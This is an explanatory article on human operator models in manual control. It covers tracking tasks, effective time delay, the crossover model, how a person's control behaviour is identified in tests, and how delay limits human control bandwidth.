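# Human operator models in manual control and the limits of human control bandwidth

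## What a human controller does in a feedback loop

Manual control is the study of how people steer machines by hand and how well they do it. It grew out of gunnery and aviation in the 1940s and is part control engineering, part experimental psychology. Its main product is the human operator model, which describes a person mathematically as one component of a control system, just as an engineer would describe a motor or a valve. A designer can use such a model to estimate, before anyone builds the aircraft, whether a pilot will hold it level in gusty air or whether pilot and aircraft together will start to oscillate.

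In the basic laboratory task, a person uses a joystick to keep a dot that drifts unpredictably on a fixed mark on a screen. The distance between the dot and the mark is the error, and whatever pushes the dot away is a disturbance. The controlled element is the system between the joystick and the dot, which is a computer program in the laboratory and an aircraft or a car outside it. The person sees an error and moves the joystick, which moves the dot and changes the error the person sees next. This loop, in which the result of each action shapes the next action, is called feedback.

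Engineers call this exercise a tracking task. The signal that drives it, either a disturbance or a moving target, is called the forcing function. A screen that shows only the error is a compensatory display. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a survey written for NATO's aerospace research group, McRuer and Krendel (1974) treat this single loop as the pattern for many tasks that look more complicated.

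### What the stick does to the dot

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the controlled element. In the simplest case, the dot's position is the stick's position multiplied by a constant. Engineers call this a pure gain and write it as K. A computer mouse works roughly this way, because the pointer moves and stops with the hand.

If the stick instead sets the dot's speed, holding the stick slightly to the left keeps the dot travelling left until the stick returns to its centre. The dot's position is then the sum of past stick positions, so the element is an integrator. Engineers write it as K/s, where dividing by s means accumulation over time. A car's heading behaves like this at low or moderate speed, because a steering wheel held at an angle keeps the car turning.

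With a double integrator, K/s², the stick sets the dot's acceleration. To move the dot a short way and leave it there, the person has to push the stick one way and then the other, starting the second push before the dot arrives. A spacecraft turning without damping is an example. McRuer and Krendel also include in this category a driver who keeps to a lane by watching only the nearby lane markings, with little view of the road ahead.

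The last element is unstable. The dot moves away from the mark by itself, and it moves faster the further away it is. Its speed is λm + Kc, where m is its distance from the mark, c is the stick position and λ is the divergence rate. At a λ of 2 per second, an uncorrected error doubles about every 0.35 seconds. A broom balanced on the palm is unstable in the same way, and so is a car that oversteers, above a certain critical speed. A person can look away from a mouse pointer for a moment without harm, but with an unstable element the error grows in the meantime and becomes harder to correct.

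### Gain, phase and delay

Real disturbances mix slow drifts with quick jerks, and a control loop responds to them very differently, so engineers consider one frequency at a time. If the stick swings left and right in a smooth wave, the dot swings at the same frequency, but its swings may be larger or smaller than the stick's and may come later. The size of the dot's swings divided by the size of the stick's is the gain at that frequency. The delay, measured in degrees with 360 to a full cycle, is the phase lag. Gain and phase lag over a range of frequencies make up the frequency response.

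A pure gain adds no phase lag. An integrator adds 90 degrees of lag at every frequency, and its gain halves whenever the frequency doubles. Each additional integrator adds another 90 degrees, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Manual Control II*. A pure time delay does not change the gain, but it adds a lag that grows with frequency. A delay of 0.2 seconds produces a lag of 36 degrees in an oscillation with a period of 2 seconds, and 180 degrees when the period is 0.4 seconds.

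The loop's effect at each frequency depends on the person's gain multiplied by that of the controlled element. The loop removes most of the error at frequencies where this product is well above one, and the person's movements make hardly any difference where it is well below one. The crossover frequency, at which the product equals one, separates the two regions and is a common measure of control bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop follows its target or reduces disturbances. The measure is slightly cautious, because for a loop that behaves like an integrator with a delay, McRuer and Krendel show that the crossover frequency never exceeds the frequency at which the output's swings have shrunk to about 70 per cent of the target's.

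A person can raise the crossover frequency by moving the stick further for each millimetre of error, but delay limits how high it can go. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has already changed sign and the correction adds to it. If the loop gain is one or more at the frequency where this happens, the oscillations never die out. The lag at crossover must therefore stay below 180 degrees, and the difference between the lag and 180 degrees is the phase margin.

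Suppose the controlled element is a single integrator. The person sends the dot back at 5 millimetres per second for every millimetre of error, but acts on what the screen showed 0.4 seconds ago. The dot has been standing 10 millimetres to the right of the mark. When the correction takes effect, the dot moves left at 50 millimetres per second and reaches the mark in 0.2 seconds. Because the person is still responding to the old error, the dot continues at full speed for another 0.2 seconds and ends up 10 millimetres to the left. The correction then starts to weaken, but by the time it reaches zero the dot is 15 millimetres to the left, farther from the mark than when it started. The next swing is larger still.

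If the delay is halved from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds and nothing else changes, the push starts to weaken just as the dot reaches the mark. The dot overshoots by 5 millimetres, and the swings then shrink. Both loops have a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, or 0.8 cycles per second. The 0.4-second delay gives a lag of 205 degrees at that frequency, 25 degrees beyond the stability limit of 180. The shorter delay reduces the lag to 147 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 33 degrees.

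Turner, Wiederman and colleagues (2026) had 14 people use a mouse to follow a dot along a curving path with a crosshair, and delayed the crosshair's response by up to 300 milliseconds (*The impact of varying cursor latency on visuomotor tracking*). People's errors grew with the delay, and their corrections became larger and less frequent. The main rhythm in the crosshair's speed fell from 2.15 cycles per second with no added delay to 0.61 at 300 milliseconds. Turner and colleagues point to the process in the calculation above, in which a correction for an old error takes effect after the target has changed direction and adds to the new error. People partly compensated by moving the mouse ahead of the target, but they still tracked worse than they did without the added delay.

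### Reaction time and effective time delay

A reaction-time test can estimate the person's own delay. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 to press a button as soon as a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the monitor and mouse. Subtracting the time each person needed to start a finger movement, measured in a separate tapping test, gave an estimate of about 131 milliseconds for detecting the flash.

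The delay that matters in continuous tracking is a different one, the effective time delay. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) defines it as transport delays, the time signals take to get through, plus the fast lags of nerve and muscle. McRuer and Krendel subtract from this sum any quick anticipation the person uses to offset part of the lag. The result is a single number, chosen so that a simple model matches the measured behaviour near the crossover frequency.

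McRuer and Krendel estimated the delay in two ways. First, they recorded the error and stick movement as a professional instructor pilot worked a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, and slid the two traces over each other until they matched by eye. The trace for the pure gain came from a relatively untrained person who was not a pilot. Second, they fitted delays to measured frequency responses for the other three elements.

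| Controlled element | What the stick movement resembled | Delay matched by eye | Delay fitted to frequency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gain, K | The accumulated error | 0.18 s | none given |
| Integrator, K/s | The error itself | 0.14 s | 0.18 s |
| Double integrator, K/s² | The speed of the error | 0.43 s | 0.33 s |
| Unstable, K/(s − 2) | The error itself | 0.07 s | 0.13 s |

The fitted values are better evidence than the matches by eye, which are rough and based on two people. In both columns, the delay is shortest for the unstable element and longest for the double integrator, where the person has to respond to how fast the error is changing. The reaction time of 213 milliseconds would be too long for two of the fitted cases and too short for the third.

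The effective time delay in tracking is shorter than a reaction time partly because the tasks differ. In a reaction-time test, a person sits still, notices that something has happened and starts a movement from rest. Someone who is tracking sees the error continuously, and their hand is already working and their muscles are already tense. McRuer and Krendel attribute most of the shortening of the delay under faster forcing functions to increased muscle tension. The effective time delay is also a net figure that includes a reduction for anticipation, while a reaction time does not. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as the typical delay for a human pilot.

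An observer cannot measure a person's delay from the visible gap between a target and the thing that follows it. In the integrator loop of the earlier calculation, a steadily moving target would stay 0.2 seconds ahead even of a person with no delay, since the dot moves only while there is some error to drive it. A peer reviewer of *Continuous psychophysics shows millisecond-scale visual processing delays are faithfully preserved*, a study that used tracking to measure visual delays, noted that in general, delay inside a feedback loop compounds and distorts the response as well as shifting it. The reviewer also put the bandwidth of human visual tracking at around 0.5 to 2 cycles per second. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) note that people follow an unpredictable target late but show no such delay with a repeating one, even though their nerves are no faster. A test of feedback control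 therefore needs a forcing function that the person cannot learn.

### From doubt to measurement

Aircraft designers wanted a mathematical model of the pilot long before they had one. In 1930, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan reported to Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee that a pilot who controlled one aircraft according to certain laws would change those laws, perhaps without noticing, when moving to another. McRuer and Krendel quote them as saying that "the various laws possible to a pilot are too numerous for a general analysis."

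They were right that people adapt, as the second column of the table shows. McRuer and Krendel argue that the larger obstacle was the lack of a mature theory of feedback until the early 1940s. The adaptation later proved regular enough to predict. People adjust to many different controlled elements so that the person and the element together behave in much the same way near crossover. This is called the crossover law.

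The Second World War produced the theory and made the work urgent, because new weapons needed people to aim them. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, worked for the British manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers until 1945. According to a historical account from the University of Cambridge, he lectured in 1942 on the firm's methods for designing gun controls. He also studied gunners in tests that simulated aiming a power-driven gun at a moving target. He recorded the handle's movements alongside the errors the gunner saw, and looked for a law that linked them.

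He hoped for a linear law, in which doubling the error doubles the response and the responses to separate errors simply add up, because the existing theory of automatic gun drives would then cover the gunner too. The real relation was not linear. Tustin found a useful nearest approximation, in which the speed of the handle depended on the error and on how fast the error was changing, after a delay. The actual movements departed from this law by being jerky and by varying in a way that looked haphazard. (The psychologist Kenneth Craik built a different model on such jerkiness, that of an intermittent servo which corrects at separate moments.)

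Tustin's lasting idea was to describe the operator's response with both a linear part, now called the describing function, and a remnant, which is whatever the linear part leaves unexplained. The describing function holds only for the conditions of the test. An engineer can calculate with it and measure the size of the remnant without assuming that a person is a linear machine. The linear approximation is still useful. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, participants tracked with altered controls, including a mirror-reversed one. A linear model accounted for most people's tracking, and a nonlinear model added comparatively little.

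After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for small research programmes on pilot dynamics. A Goodyear Aircraft group built analog computer models for particular tasks, while teams at the Franklin Institute, Princeton and a firm called Control Specialists used statistical correlation to extract the pilot's response from recordings. A 1957 report combined the scattered data into predictive models. McRuer, Graham and colleagues then systematically varied the controlled element and the forcing function in an Air Force study, *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965). By 1974 McRuer and Krendel could say that more was known than remained to be learned about some kinds of single-loop task, but the same was not true of tasks with several loops at once.

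Whether a person can control a process with a given display depends on the person's effective time delay in that task, the speed of the disturbances and the behaviour of the controlled element. The classic figures come from favourable conditions. McRuer and Krendel describe the operators as highly motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention, in experiments that avoided disruptive surroundings, and they regard the results as the best that pilots can be expected to achieve. A tired or distracted operator will usually have less bandwidth than the published figures.

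## How to measure a person's control behaviour in a tracking test

An engineer has to run a tracking test to learn what a particular operator can do with a particular machine. The engineer chooses a controlled element, a display and a forcing function, trains the operator until the scores settle, and then records the error and the stick movement. The engineer then estimates the describing function and the remnant from the recordings, fits a model with a few parameters, and checks the model against runs not used in the fit.

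### Choosing the task

The controlled element should behave like the real machine at the frequencies where the person has to act. A student exercise from Delft University of Technology shows how to study one influence at a time. Its ten tasks start with an integrator and a compensatory display. Other tasks replace the integrator with a pure gain or a double or triple integrator, speed up or slow down the forcing function, or add a 0.2-second delay. For each task, the students report the typical size of the error and stick movement, and how much each varies within and between people.

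The compensatory display is the easiest to analyse because the error is the only signal the person can respond to. On a pursuit display, which shows the target and the controlled output separately, a person can respond to the target's own movement as well as to the error. Separating the two responses requires two independent forcing functions, one that moves the target and one that disturbs the controlled element. *Manual Control Cybernetics*, a review by Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), says that until recently researchers had almost never tried this.

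The stick also affects the effective time delay, which McRuer and Krendel found to be about 0.1 seconds longer with a freely moving stick than with one held by stiff springs.

### Why the forcing function is a sum of sine waves

A sum of many unrelated sine waves looks random, so the operator cannot learn it, but the analyst knows exactly which waves it contains. In *Time-Varying Human Operator Identification With Box-Jenkins Models*, Ortiz Moya, Pool and colleagues (2025) used ten waves in a run of 81.92 seconds. The waves complete 3, 5, 8, 13, 22, 34, 53, 86, 139 and 229 cycles in that time.

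Because every wave completes a whole number of cycles, its power stays at one frequency in the computed spectrum. None of the ten cycle counts is a multiple of another, so any overtones that a nonlinear response produces at two or three times one wave's frequency don't overlap with the other waves. A nonlinear response can also produce sums of frequencies, however, and these can overlap. For example, the waves with 3 and 5 cycles can together produce a response at the frequency of the wave with 8.

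The waves range from 0.23 to 17.6 radians per second, which covers the frequencies at which people can control. Their size falls from 1.19 degrees for the slowest to 0.025 degrees for the fastest, so the experimenter can measure how the person responds to fast waves without making the task much harder.

McRuer and Krendel rank recorded noise as the next best input after a sum of sine waves. Noise is just as hard to predict, but it has power at every frequency, which masks the remnant. A sum of sine waves has power only at its component frequencies, so any stick movement at the frequencies in between must be remnant.

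### Practice, motivation and what to report

People get better at tracking over days of practice. Jackson (1967), in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, tested people on single and double integrators, in some cases for ten days or more. Their gain and delay changed significantly with training. McRuer and Krendel report that gain rises and delay falls. A test on the first day therefore understates how well the person will eventually track.

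Effort also affects the results. A person who lets small errors pass will show a lower gain than one who corrects every error, even if both can see and move equally quickly. McRuer and Krendel describe a pilot whose response varied widely from run to run at low frequencies, where slackness had little effect on his performance, but hardly at all near the crossover frequency. When he controlled an unstable element, his response barely varied at any frequency. They recommend briefing pilots carefully, since they may otherwise treat an abstract simulator like a pinball machine. They also warn that a highly motivated subject may unintentionally produce the results he thinks the experimenter wants.

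A figure for delay or bandwidth means little unless the report also states the test conditions, which McRuer and Krendel sort into four groups. The task variables are the controlled element, display, stick and forcing function. The environment includes vibration, acceleration, temperature, noise and lighting. The procedure covers the instructions, the training schedule and the order of the trials, which should differ between subjects so that practice and fatigue do not favour one condition. The operator variables include training, motivation, fatigue and physical condition.

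### Recovering the person's response from inside the loop

The stick movement is partly a response to the error and partly remnant. The error, in turn, comes partly from the forcing function and partly from earlier stick movements. At any one frequency, let I be the target's movement, E the error, C the stick movement and N the remnant. Yp is the person's describing function and Yc the frequency response of the controlled element. Then C = Yp·E + N, and E = I − Yc·C. Solving the two equations gives:

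C = (Yp·I + N) / (1 + Yp·Yc)

E = (I − Yc·N) / (1 + Yp·Yc)

The remnant appears in both signals, but the analyst can remove it because it is unrelated to the forcing function. A cross-spectrum measures what two signals have in common at each frequency. To compute it, the analyst multiplies the two signals' amplitudes, subtracts one phase from the other, and treats the results as the length and angle of a vector, then averages these vectors over many runs. When one of the two signals is the forcing function, anything that keeps a fixed phase relative to it remains after averaging, while the remnant, whose phase varies from run to run, averages towards zero.

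If the forcing function has power S, its cross-spectrum with the stick is Yp·S / (1 + Yp·Yc), and its cross-spectrum with the error is S / (1 + Yp·Yc). Dividing the first by the second gives Yp, the person's response. Any remnant left after averaging adds scatter to the estimate, but this scatter shrinks with more runs.

It is tempting to leave out the forcing function and divide the cross-spectrum of error and stick by the power spectrum of the error. With w as the share of the error's power that comes from the forcing function, the formula that McRuer and Krendel give for this shortcut works out as a weighted average:

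w·Yp + (1 − w)·(−1/Yc)

When the remnant is large, w is small and the result approaches −1/Yc, which contains no information about the person, only about the machine. A blindfolded person waggling the stick at random would produce the same result, because the waggling moves the dot and the calculation treats the resulting error as the cause of the waggling. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in the field.

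Suppose the controlled element is an integrator that moves the dot at one unit per second for each unit of stick. The person moves the stick 4 units for each unit of error, after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 8 radians per second, −1/Yc has a gain of 8 and happens to have almost the same phase as the person's response. If half the error's power comes from remnant, the shortcut gives a gain of about 6, which is 50% above the true value of 4. If nearly all the power comes from remnant, it gives about 8. An estimate of −1/Yc, multiplied by Yc, gives a gain of one with a lag of 180 degrees, so the loop would appear to be on the edge of oscillation at every frequency, whatever the person was doing.

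### Remnant, coherence and variance accounted for

To estimate the remnant, the analyst measures the power of the stick signal between the forcing frequencies and interpolates to estimate the remnant's contribution at those frequencies. The feedback loop has already altered this power, so the analyst multiplies it by |1 + Yp·Yc|² to recover the remnant that the person put in.

Coherence is the share of a signal's power at one frequency that is linearly related to the forcing function. For the stick signal, it is the squared magnitude of the cross-spectrum between the stick and the forcing function, divided by the product of their power spectra. It equals one when there is no remnant. McRuer and Krendel point out that the value depends on the width of the frequency band analysed. As the band around a sine wave narrows, coherence approaches one however large the remnant is. Coherence values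 from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used bands of similar width.

Variance accounted for is a single figure for a whole run. To calculate it, analysts divide the sum of the squared differences between the recorded and predicted stick positions by the sum of the squared recorded positions, then subtract the result from one. They usually give the figure as a percentage.

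A low value of either measure can have several causes. The forcing function may simply have no power at that frequency. In *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025), coherence was high up to the cutoff frequency of the input and then fell steeply, which tells us nothing about the person above the cutoff. Where the input does have power, a low value may mean that the person is noisy, nonlinear or changing. McRuer and Krendel show how to tell these apart with a sum of sine waves:

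| If the person were | Describing function | Stick power between the forcing frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and constant | Same at any input size | None |
| Linear, acting at fixed intervals | Same at any input size | Separate lines |
| Linear, with randomly varying gain or delay | Same at any input size | Smooth, and grows with the input |
| Nonlinear and constant | Changes with input size | Separate lines |
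| Linear, with added noise | Same at any input size | Lines or smooth, and does not depend on the input |

The measurements McRuer and Krendel reviewed fit random variation best. The remnant was smooth, the describing function hardly changed with the size of the input, and the remnant's power grew with that of the error. A small remnant remained even without a forcing function. They tentatively attribute the variation to a fluctuating delay, but admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Uneven timing of separate corrections is another possible source. The remnant was larger on the double integrator.

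Comparing the describing functions from early and late runs will show slow changes from learning or fatigue, which averaging over the whole session would hide.

### Fitting parameters in the time domain

With ten sine waves in the test signal, the describing function is a list of ten gains and ten phases. Fitting a model reduces these to a few numbers. Ortiz Moya and colleagues use a common form with a gain, a delay, a time constant for the response to how fast the error changes, and the natural frequency and damping of the arm muscles. McRuer and Krendel favour measuring the describing function before fitting a model, because the measurement doesn't depend on a model chosen in advance and keeps the remnant separate.

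Time-domain methods skip this step and adjust the model's parameters until its output matches the recording. Jackson built a circuit that continuously adjusted a gain and a delay while the person tracked, and spectral analysis confirmed the gain and delay values.

Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, fitted one model with six parameters to six runs of 15 seconds each, in which a pilot moved a simulated drone 10 or 20 metres to a marker. This is far less data than a spectral analysis would need. They fitted the model to the drone's position because a model fitted to the stick commands had failed to bring the drone to its goal. However, they show the quality of the fit only in a plot, without a score or a test on new runs. The pilot could also see a fixed goal from the start and plan the whole movement, so the model may not describe responses to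 unpredictable disturbances.

### Following a person who changes

All the methods described so far assume that the person behaves the same way throughout the recording. Mulder and colleagues object that long measurements average out adaptation, which is often the only reason for keeping a person in the loop. Newer methods update the parameters with every sample and give older data gradually less weight.

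Ortiz Moya and colleagues compared two models, ARX and Box-Jenkins. An ARX model predicts the next stick position from recent stick positions and errors. It is quick to compute, but it forces the remnant to share the dynamics of the person's response, which biases the estimates. A Box-Jenkins model uses a separate filter for the remnant, which makes the best parameters harder to find. They tested both models on 100 simulated runs for each condition, in which the true parameters were known, and on five runs from each of three people. Each run lasted 81.92 seconds, and halfway through, the controlled element changed abruptly from roughly an integrator to roughly a double integrator.

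In simulated runs without a change, the Box-Jenkins model removed most of the bias. In one set of these runs, both models explained about the same share of the variance, although two of the four ARX coefficients were typically off by around 50 per cent. A model can therefore predict stick movements well even when its parameters describe the person inaccurately.

When the estimates were updated continuously with a memory of about 2.6 seconds, the ranking of the two models was less clear. The Box-Jenkins estimates took five times as long to settle after the change and were sometimes unstable. ARX showed the three people's adaptation more clearly. The two models also needed different delays for the same 15 runs, on average 0.225 seconds for ARX and 0.275 seconds for Box-Jenkins. In a loop with a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, that difference corresponds to 14 degrees of phase margin.

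Both models held the delay fixed within a run. *Human-Operator Identification with Time-Varying ARX Models* makes the same assumption, and a Delft thesis, *Time-varying identification of human effective time delay in manual control* (2025), tests an extension of ARX meant to let the delay vary within a run. To judge how well such methods detect a change, *Online Identification and Detection of Manual Control Adaptation with Recursive Time Series* had eight participants press a button when they noticed that the controlled element had got worse.

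### Checking the fit on fresh data

A model with enough parameters can match the quirks of the runs used to fit it, so it should be judged by how well it predicts other runs. In *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks*, Terunuma, Nakamura and Hatanaka (2026) had one trained person in a virtual-reality headset turn a simulated object towards a new direction every 15 seconds, for twelve trials (180 seconds in all). They fitted a model to the first six trials and tested it on the last six.

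With one setting of the controller that linked the person to the simulated robots, the model's fit was 69 per cent on the first six trials, which were used to fit it, and 66 per cent on the last six. With another setting, it fell from 78 to 52 per cent. (On the usual definition in the software used, a fit of 52 per cent corresponds to about 77 per cent of variance accounted for.) The second setting thus gave a better fit but a worse prediction. Either the model had matched noise in the first six trials or the person had changed by the last six. Fitting the model to the odd-numbered trials and testing it on the even-numbered ones would help to decide, because a slow change in the person would affect both sets alike.

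## How to predict tracking performance with the crossover model

The crossover model predicts how well people will track from two numbers, the crossover frequency and the effective time delay. It puts the crossover law into a formula. Near the crossover frequency, the combined frequency response of the person and the controlled element is approximately

Yp·Yc = ωc·exp(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, ωc is the crossover frequency and τ is the effective time delay. Dividing by jω represents an integrator, and exp(−jωτ) represents a pure delay, which adds a lag of ωτ radians. The loop therefore behaves like an integrator with a delay near crossover, whatever machine a trained person is controlling. McRuer and Krendel regard this as the only pattern common to the measurements that has any claim to general use.

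### How people adapt to the controlled element

Since the law fixes the product of Yp and Yc, the person has to supply whatever the machine lacks.

| Controlled element | What the person adds | Person's response near crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Pure gain, K | Lag | Kp·exp(−jωτ) / (jω) |
| Integrator, K/s | Gain only | Kp·exp(−jωτ) |
| Integrator with a lag, K/[s(Ts + 1)] | Some lead | Kp·(Tjω + 1)·exp(−jωτ) |
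| Double integrator, K/s² | Full lead | Kp·jω·exp(−jωτ) |

When people control a pure gain, they respond to the accumulated error, which is a lag. A double integrator requires them to respond to how fast the error is changing, which is called lead because the response runs ahead of the error.

An integrator with a lag lies between the plain integrator and the double integrator. The stick sets the dot's speed, but the speed takes time to build up, as the roll of a conventional aircraft does after the pilot moves the ailerons. In McRuer and Krendel's example, the lag's time constant T was a third of a second, and the operator produced a lead with about the same time constant, so the lead cancelled the lag.

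Other combinations of operator response and controlled element would work badly or not at all. If a person responds to a pure gain in proportion to the error, the loop gain is the same at every frequency. It must stay below one because, at some frequency, the delay makes the correction half a cycle late. Even a constant error would then shrink by less than half. If the response to a double integrator is proportional, the loop lags by 180 degrees even without the delay, so the delay makes it unstable at any gain. An integrator-like loop avoids both problems because its gain is high for slow errors and its lag of 90 degrees leaves another 90 for the delay.

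This shows why the arrangement is good engineering, but it doesn't explain why people adopt it. In *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, Bachelder and Aponso (2021) note that the literature offers little justification beyond sound servo design, and they look for another in the trade-off between performance and mental workload.

The adjustment affects the delay. In McRuer and Krendel's rough readings from one trained operator's time traces, the delay was by far the longest with the double integrator, but smaller amounts of lead also lengthened it. The delay rose from 0.14 seconds for the integrator to 0.16 for the integrator with a lag, and from 0.07 for a mild divergence to 0.20 for a divergence combined with a lag.

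People also compensate for the stick's sensitivity. If an engineer doubles the controlled element's gain, a practised operator halves the stick movements and the crossover frequency stays the same. Making the stick more sensitive therefore doesn't usually increase control bandwidth.

### Phase margin and the stability limit

At the crossover frequency the integrator contributes a lag of π/2 radians and the delay contributes ωcτ. Subtracting both from π radians, or 180 degrees, gives the phase margin:

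phase margin = π − π/2 − ωcτ = π/2 − ωcτ

The phase margin is zero when ωcτ = π/2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the crossover frequency cannot exceed 7.9 radians per second (1.25 cycles per second). A safer margin of 45 degrees, or π/4 radians, halves this limit to 3.9 radians per second.

A loop with a positive phase margin may still overshoot. McRuer and Krendel show that an error dies away without oscillating only if ωcτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For a 0.2-second delay, this limits the crossover frequency to 1.8 radians per second, less than half the bandwidth available at a 45-degree phase margin.

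### Which disturbances feedback can reduce

It would be natural to assume that a loop reduces every disturbance slower than its crossover frequency. A delayed loop does rather worse. If G stands for the product Yp·Yc, feedback divides the error that a disturbance would otherwise cause by |1 + G|. The error shrinks where this quantity is greater than one and grows where it is less than one. Under the crossover law,

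|1 + G|² = 1 + (ωc/ω)² − 2(ωc/ω)·sin(ωτ)

The right-hand side exceeds one only if ωc is greater than 2ω·sin(ωτ). At a 45-degree phase margin, ωcτ is π/4, so the boundary lies where ωτ·sin(ωτ) = π/8. The lowest solution is ωτ = 0.65. At the boundary, the period 2π/ω is 9.7τ, or about ten delays.

The same formula gives the error that remains at other periods:

| Period of the disturbance | Period if the delay is 0.2 s | Error, as a share of the error without control |
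|---|---|---|
| 100 delays | 20 s | 8% |
| 40 delays | 8 s | 20% |
| 20 delays | 4 s | 42% |
| 10 delays | 2 s | 96% |
| 8 delays (crossover) | 1.6 s | 131% |
| 5 delays | 1 s | 223% |
| 3 delays | 0.6 s | 143% |
| 2 delays | 0.4 s | 97% |

A person with a 0.2-second delay can remove four-fifths of a disturbance that repeats every eight seconds, but almost none of one that repeats every two seconds. If the disturbance repeats every second, the error is more than twice as large as it would be if the person let go of the stick. As the period shortens further, the loop gain soon becomes so low that the person's movements have little effect on the error.

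A different gain would not move the boundary far. The boundary is at 12 delays with a cautious phase margin of 60 degrees, and at a little over 8 with 30 degrees. Even at the edge of instability, feedback does not help with disturbances that have periods between about 2 and 6.5 delays. A higher gain mainly suppresses slow disturbances better and amplifies faster ones more.

The calculation assumes that the person sees only the error, cannot predict the disturbance, and keeps a constant gain and delay. It leaves out the remnant, which adds error. It also compares the loop with the machine left alone, which makes no sense for an unstable element because its output would diverge without control. The crossover law must also hold at the frequencies in question. The ten-delay boundary lies at 83 per cent of the crossover frequency, where the law is most accurate. The peak near five delays is at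 1.6 times the crossover frequency, so its height is less certain.

A more detailed model gives nearly the same boundary. In *Effects of Target Trajectory Bandwidth on Manual Control Behavior*, Van der El, Pool and colleagues (2020) calculated the response of a typical person on a double integrator, with separate terms for the reaction to the error and for the muscles. Together these terms amount to a delay of about 0.39 seconds. The model amplifies errors at frequencies between roughly 1.5 and 6 radians per second. The lower frequency has a period of 4.2 seconds, or nearly 11 delays.

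### How large the error will be

At frequencies well below crossover, |1 + G| is close to ωc/ω, so the share of the error that remains is about ω/ωc. If the target's power is spread evenly from zero up to a bandwidth ωi, averaging the square of this share over the band gives what McRuer and Krendel call the one-third law:

mean-squared error / mean-squared target movement = (1/3)·(ωi/ωc)²

For a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a target bandwidth of 2.5, the ratio is 0.09. Its square root is 0.30, so the typical error is 30 per cent of the typical target movement. With the same target and a crossover frequency of 3.25, the typical error is 44 per cent.

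The law leaves out the amplification just described, so it increasingly underestimates the error as the target's bandwidth approaches the crossover frequency. Integrating the full formula, with a delay of 0.18 seconds in the first case and 0.33 in the second, gives errors of 32 and 56 per cent. The simple law is accurate enough only for the first case. Both methods count only the error that comes from the target, and the person's remnant adds to it.

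### The 1965 experiments and the adjustment rules

The crossover frequencies and delays in these examples come from the 1965 experiments by McRuer and colleagues. They wanted to check an existing model of the pilot and make it more accurate and detailed. Operators used a side stick to control a wide range of idealised elements, chosen to evoke every kind of response in the earlier table, from lag to lead.

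The experimenters combined these elements with three targets, each a sum of ten sine waves. According to van der El and colleagues, the targets had bandwidths of 1.5, 2.5 and 4 radians per second but equal power, with a typical movement of 1.27 centimetres. Waves above the bandwidth were much smaller. Keeping the power equal required changing the size of every wave, so the experiment could not vary bandwidth alone.

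At a target bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second, the fitted crossover frequency was 4.75 radians per second for the integrator and 3.25 for the double integrator. The crossover law matched the measured gains better than the measured phases. With an unstable element, the gain fell somewhat less steeply with frequency than the law predicts.

From these and other measurements McRuer and Krendel compiled a set of adjustment rules, which let an analyst predict the behaviour of an operator on a new machine:

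1. Choose the lag, gain or lead that makes the whole loop resemble an integrator near crossover and leaves it with a high gain at low frequencies.
2. Look up the base delay, τ0, which is the delay for a very slow target. It depends mainly on how much lead the person has to supply.
3. Set the crossover frequency at the point where a loop with this delay would just be on the stability limit. If the loop is an integrator with a delay, that is π/(2τ0).
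4. Subtract 0.08 seconds from the delay for every radian per second of target bandwidth. The crossover frequency hardly changes, so the shorter delay becomes phase margin.

The third rule is based on how people behave, although nobody would design a loop with no margin. When there is no target movement or disturbance, small movements still circulate through the loop for as long as the person is actively controlling it, as they would in a loop with zero margin. As the target gets faster, the operator tenses their muscles, which shortens the delay and creates a margin.

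A rough check is possible with the two fitted cases, taking the base delay from the measured crossover frequency:

| | Integrator | Double integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted crossover frequency | 4.75 rad/s | 3.25 rad/s |
| Base delay, π/(2ωc) | 0.33 s | 0.48 s |
| Delay by the fourth rule | 0.13 s | 0.28 s |
| Fitted delay | 0.18 s | 0.33 s |
| Phase margin by the rule | 54° | 37° |
| Phase margin from the fit | 41° | 29° |

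The rule gets the direction and rough size right, but in both cases it underestimates the delay by 0.05 seconds, which makes the loop look more stable than it was. McRuer and Krendel offer it as a first approximation. An engineer who needs to know whether a loop has 40 or 50 degrees of phase margin will have to measure it.

Other laboratories have found the same basic pattern. McRuer and Krendel compare three sets of measurements on a pure gain, an integrator and a double integrator, and find them remarkably consistent. They attribute most of the remaining differences to the forcing function or the stick. *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays* (Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno, 1966) used only one subject, a colleague of the researchers, who tracked each combination of conditions three times. To show that he was representative, they compared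 his responses with those of a larger group of pilots on four kinds of element. The comparison supports using him as a stand-in for trained pilots, but it provides little information about how much individual pilots differ.

### Why people turn down their gain when the target is too fast

Tracking a faster target requires more bandwidth, and people initially keep their crossover frequency well above the target bandwidth. When the target bandwidth gets too high, they respond less strongly and their crossover frequency drops below it, which is called crossover regression. McRuer and Krendel place its onset where the target bandwidth nears or exceeds 0.8 times the basic crossover frequency. For the fitted cases above, the threshold would be 3.8 radians per second for the integrator and 2.6 for the double integrator.

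This happens because feedback amplifies a band of frequencies. While the target's frequencies stay below this band, a higher gain reduces the error. Once much of the target's power falls inside the band, the person's own corrections produce a large part of the error, and a lower gain adds less of it.

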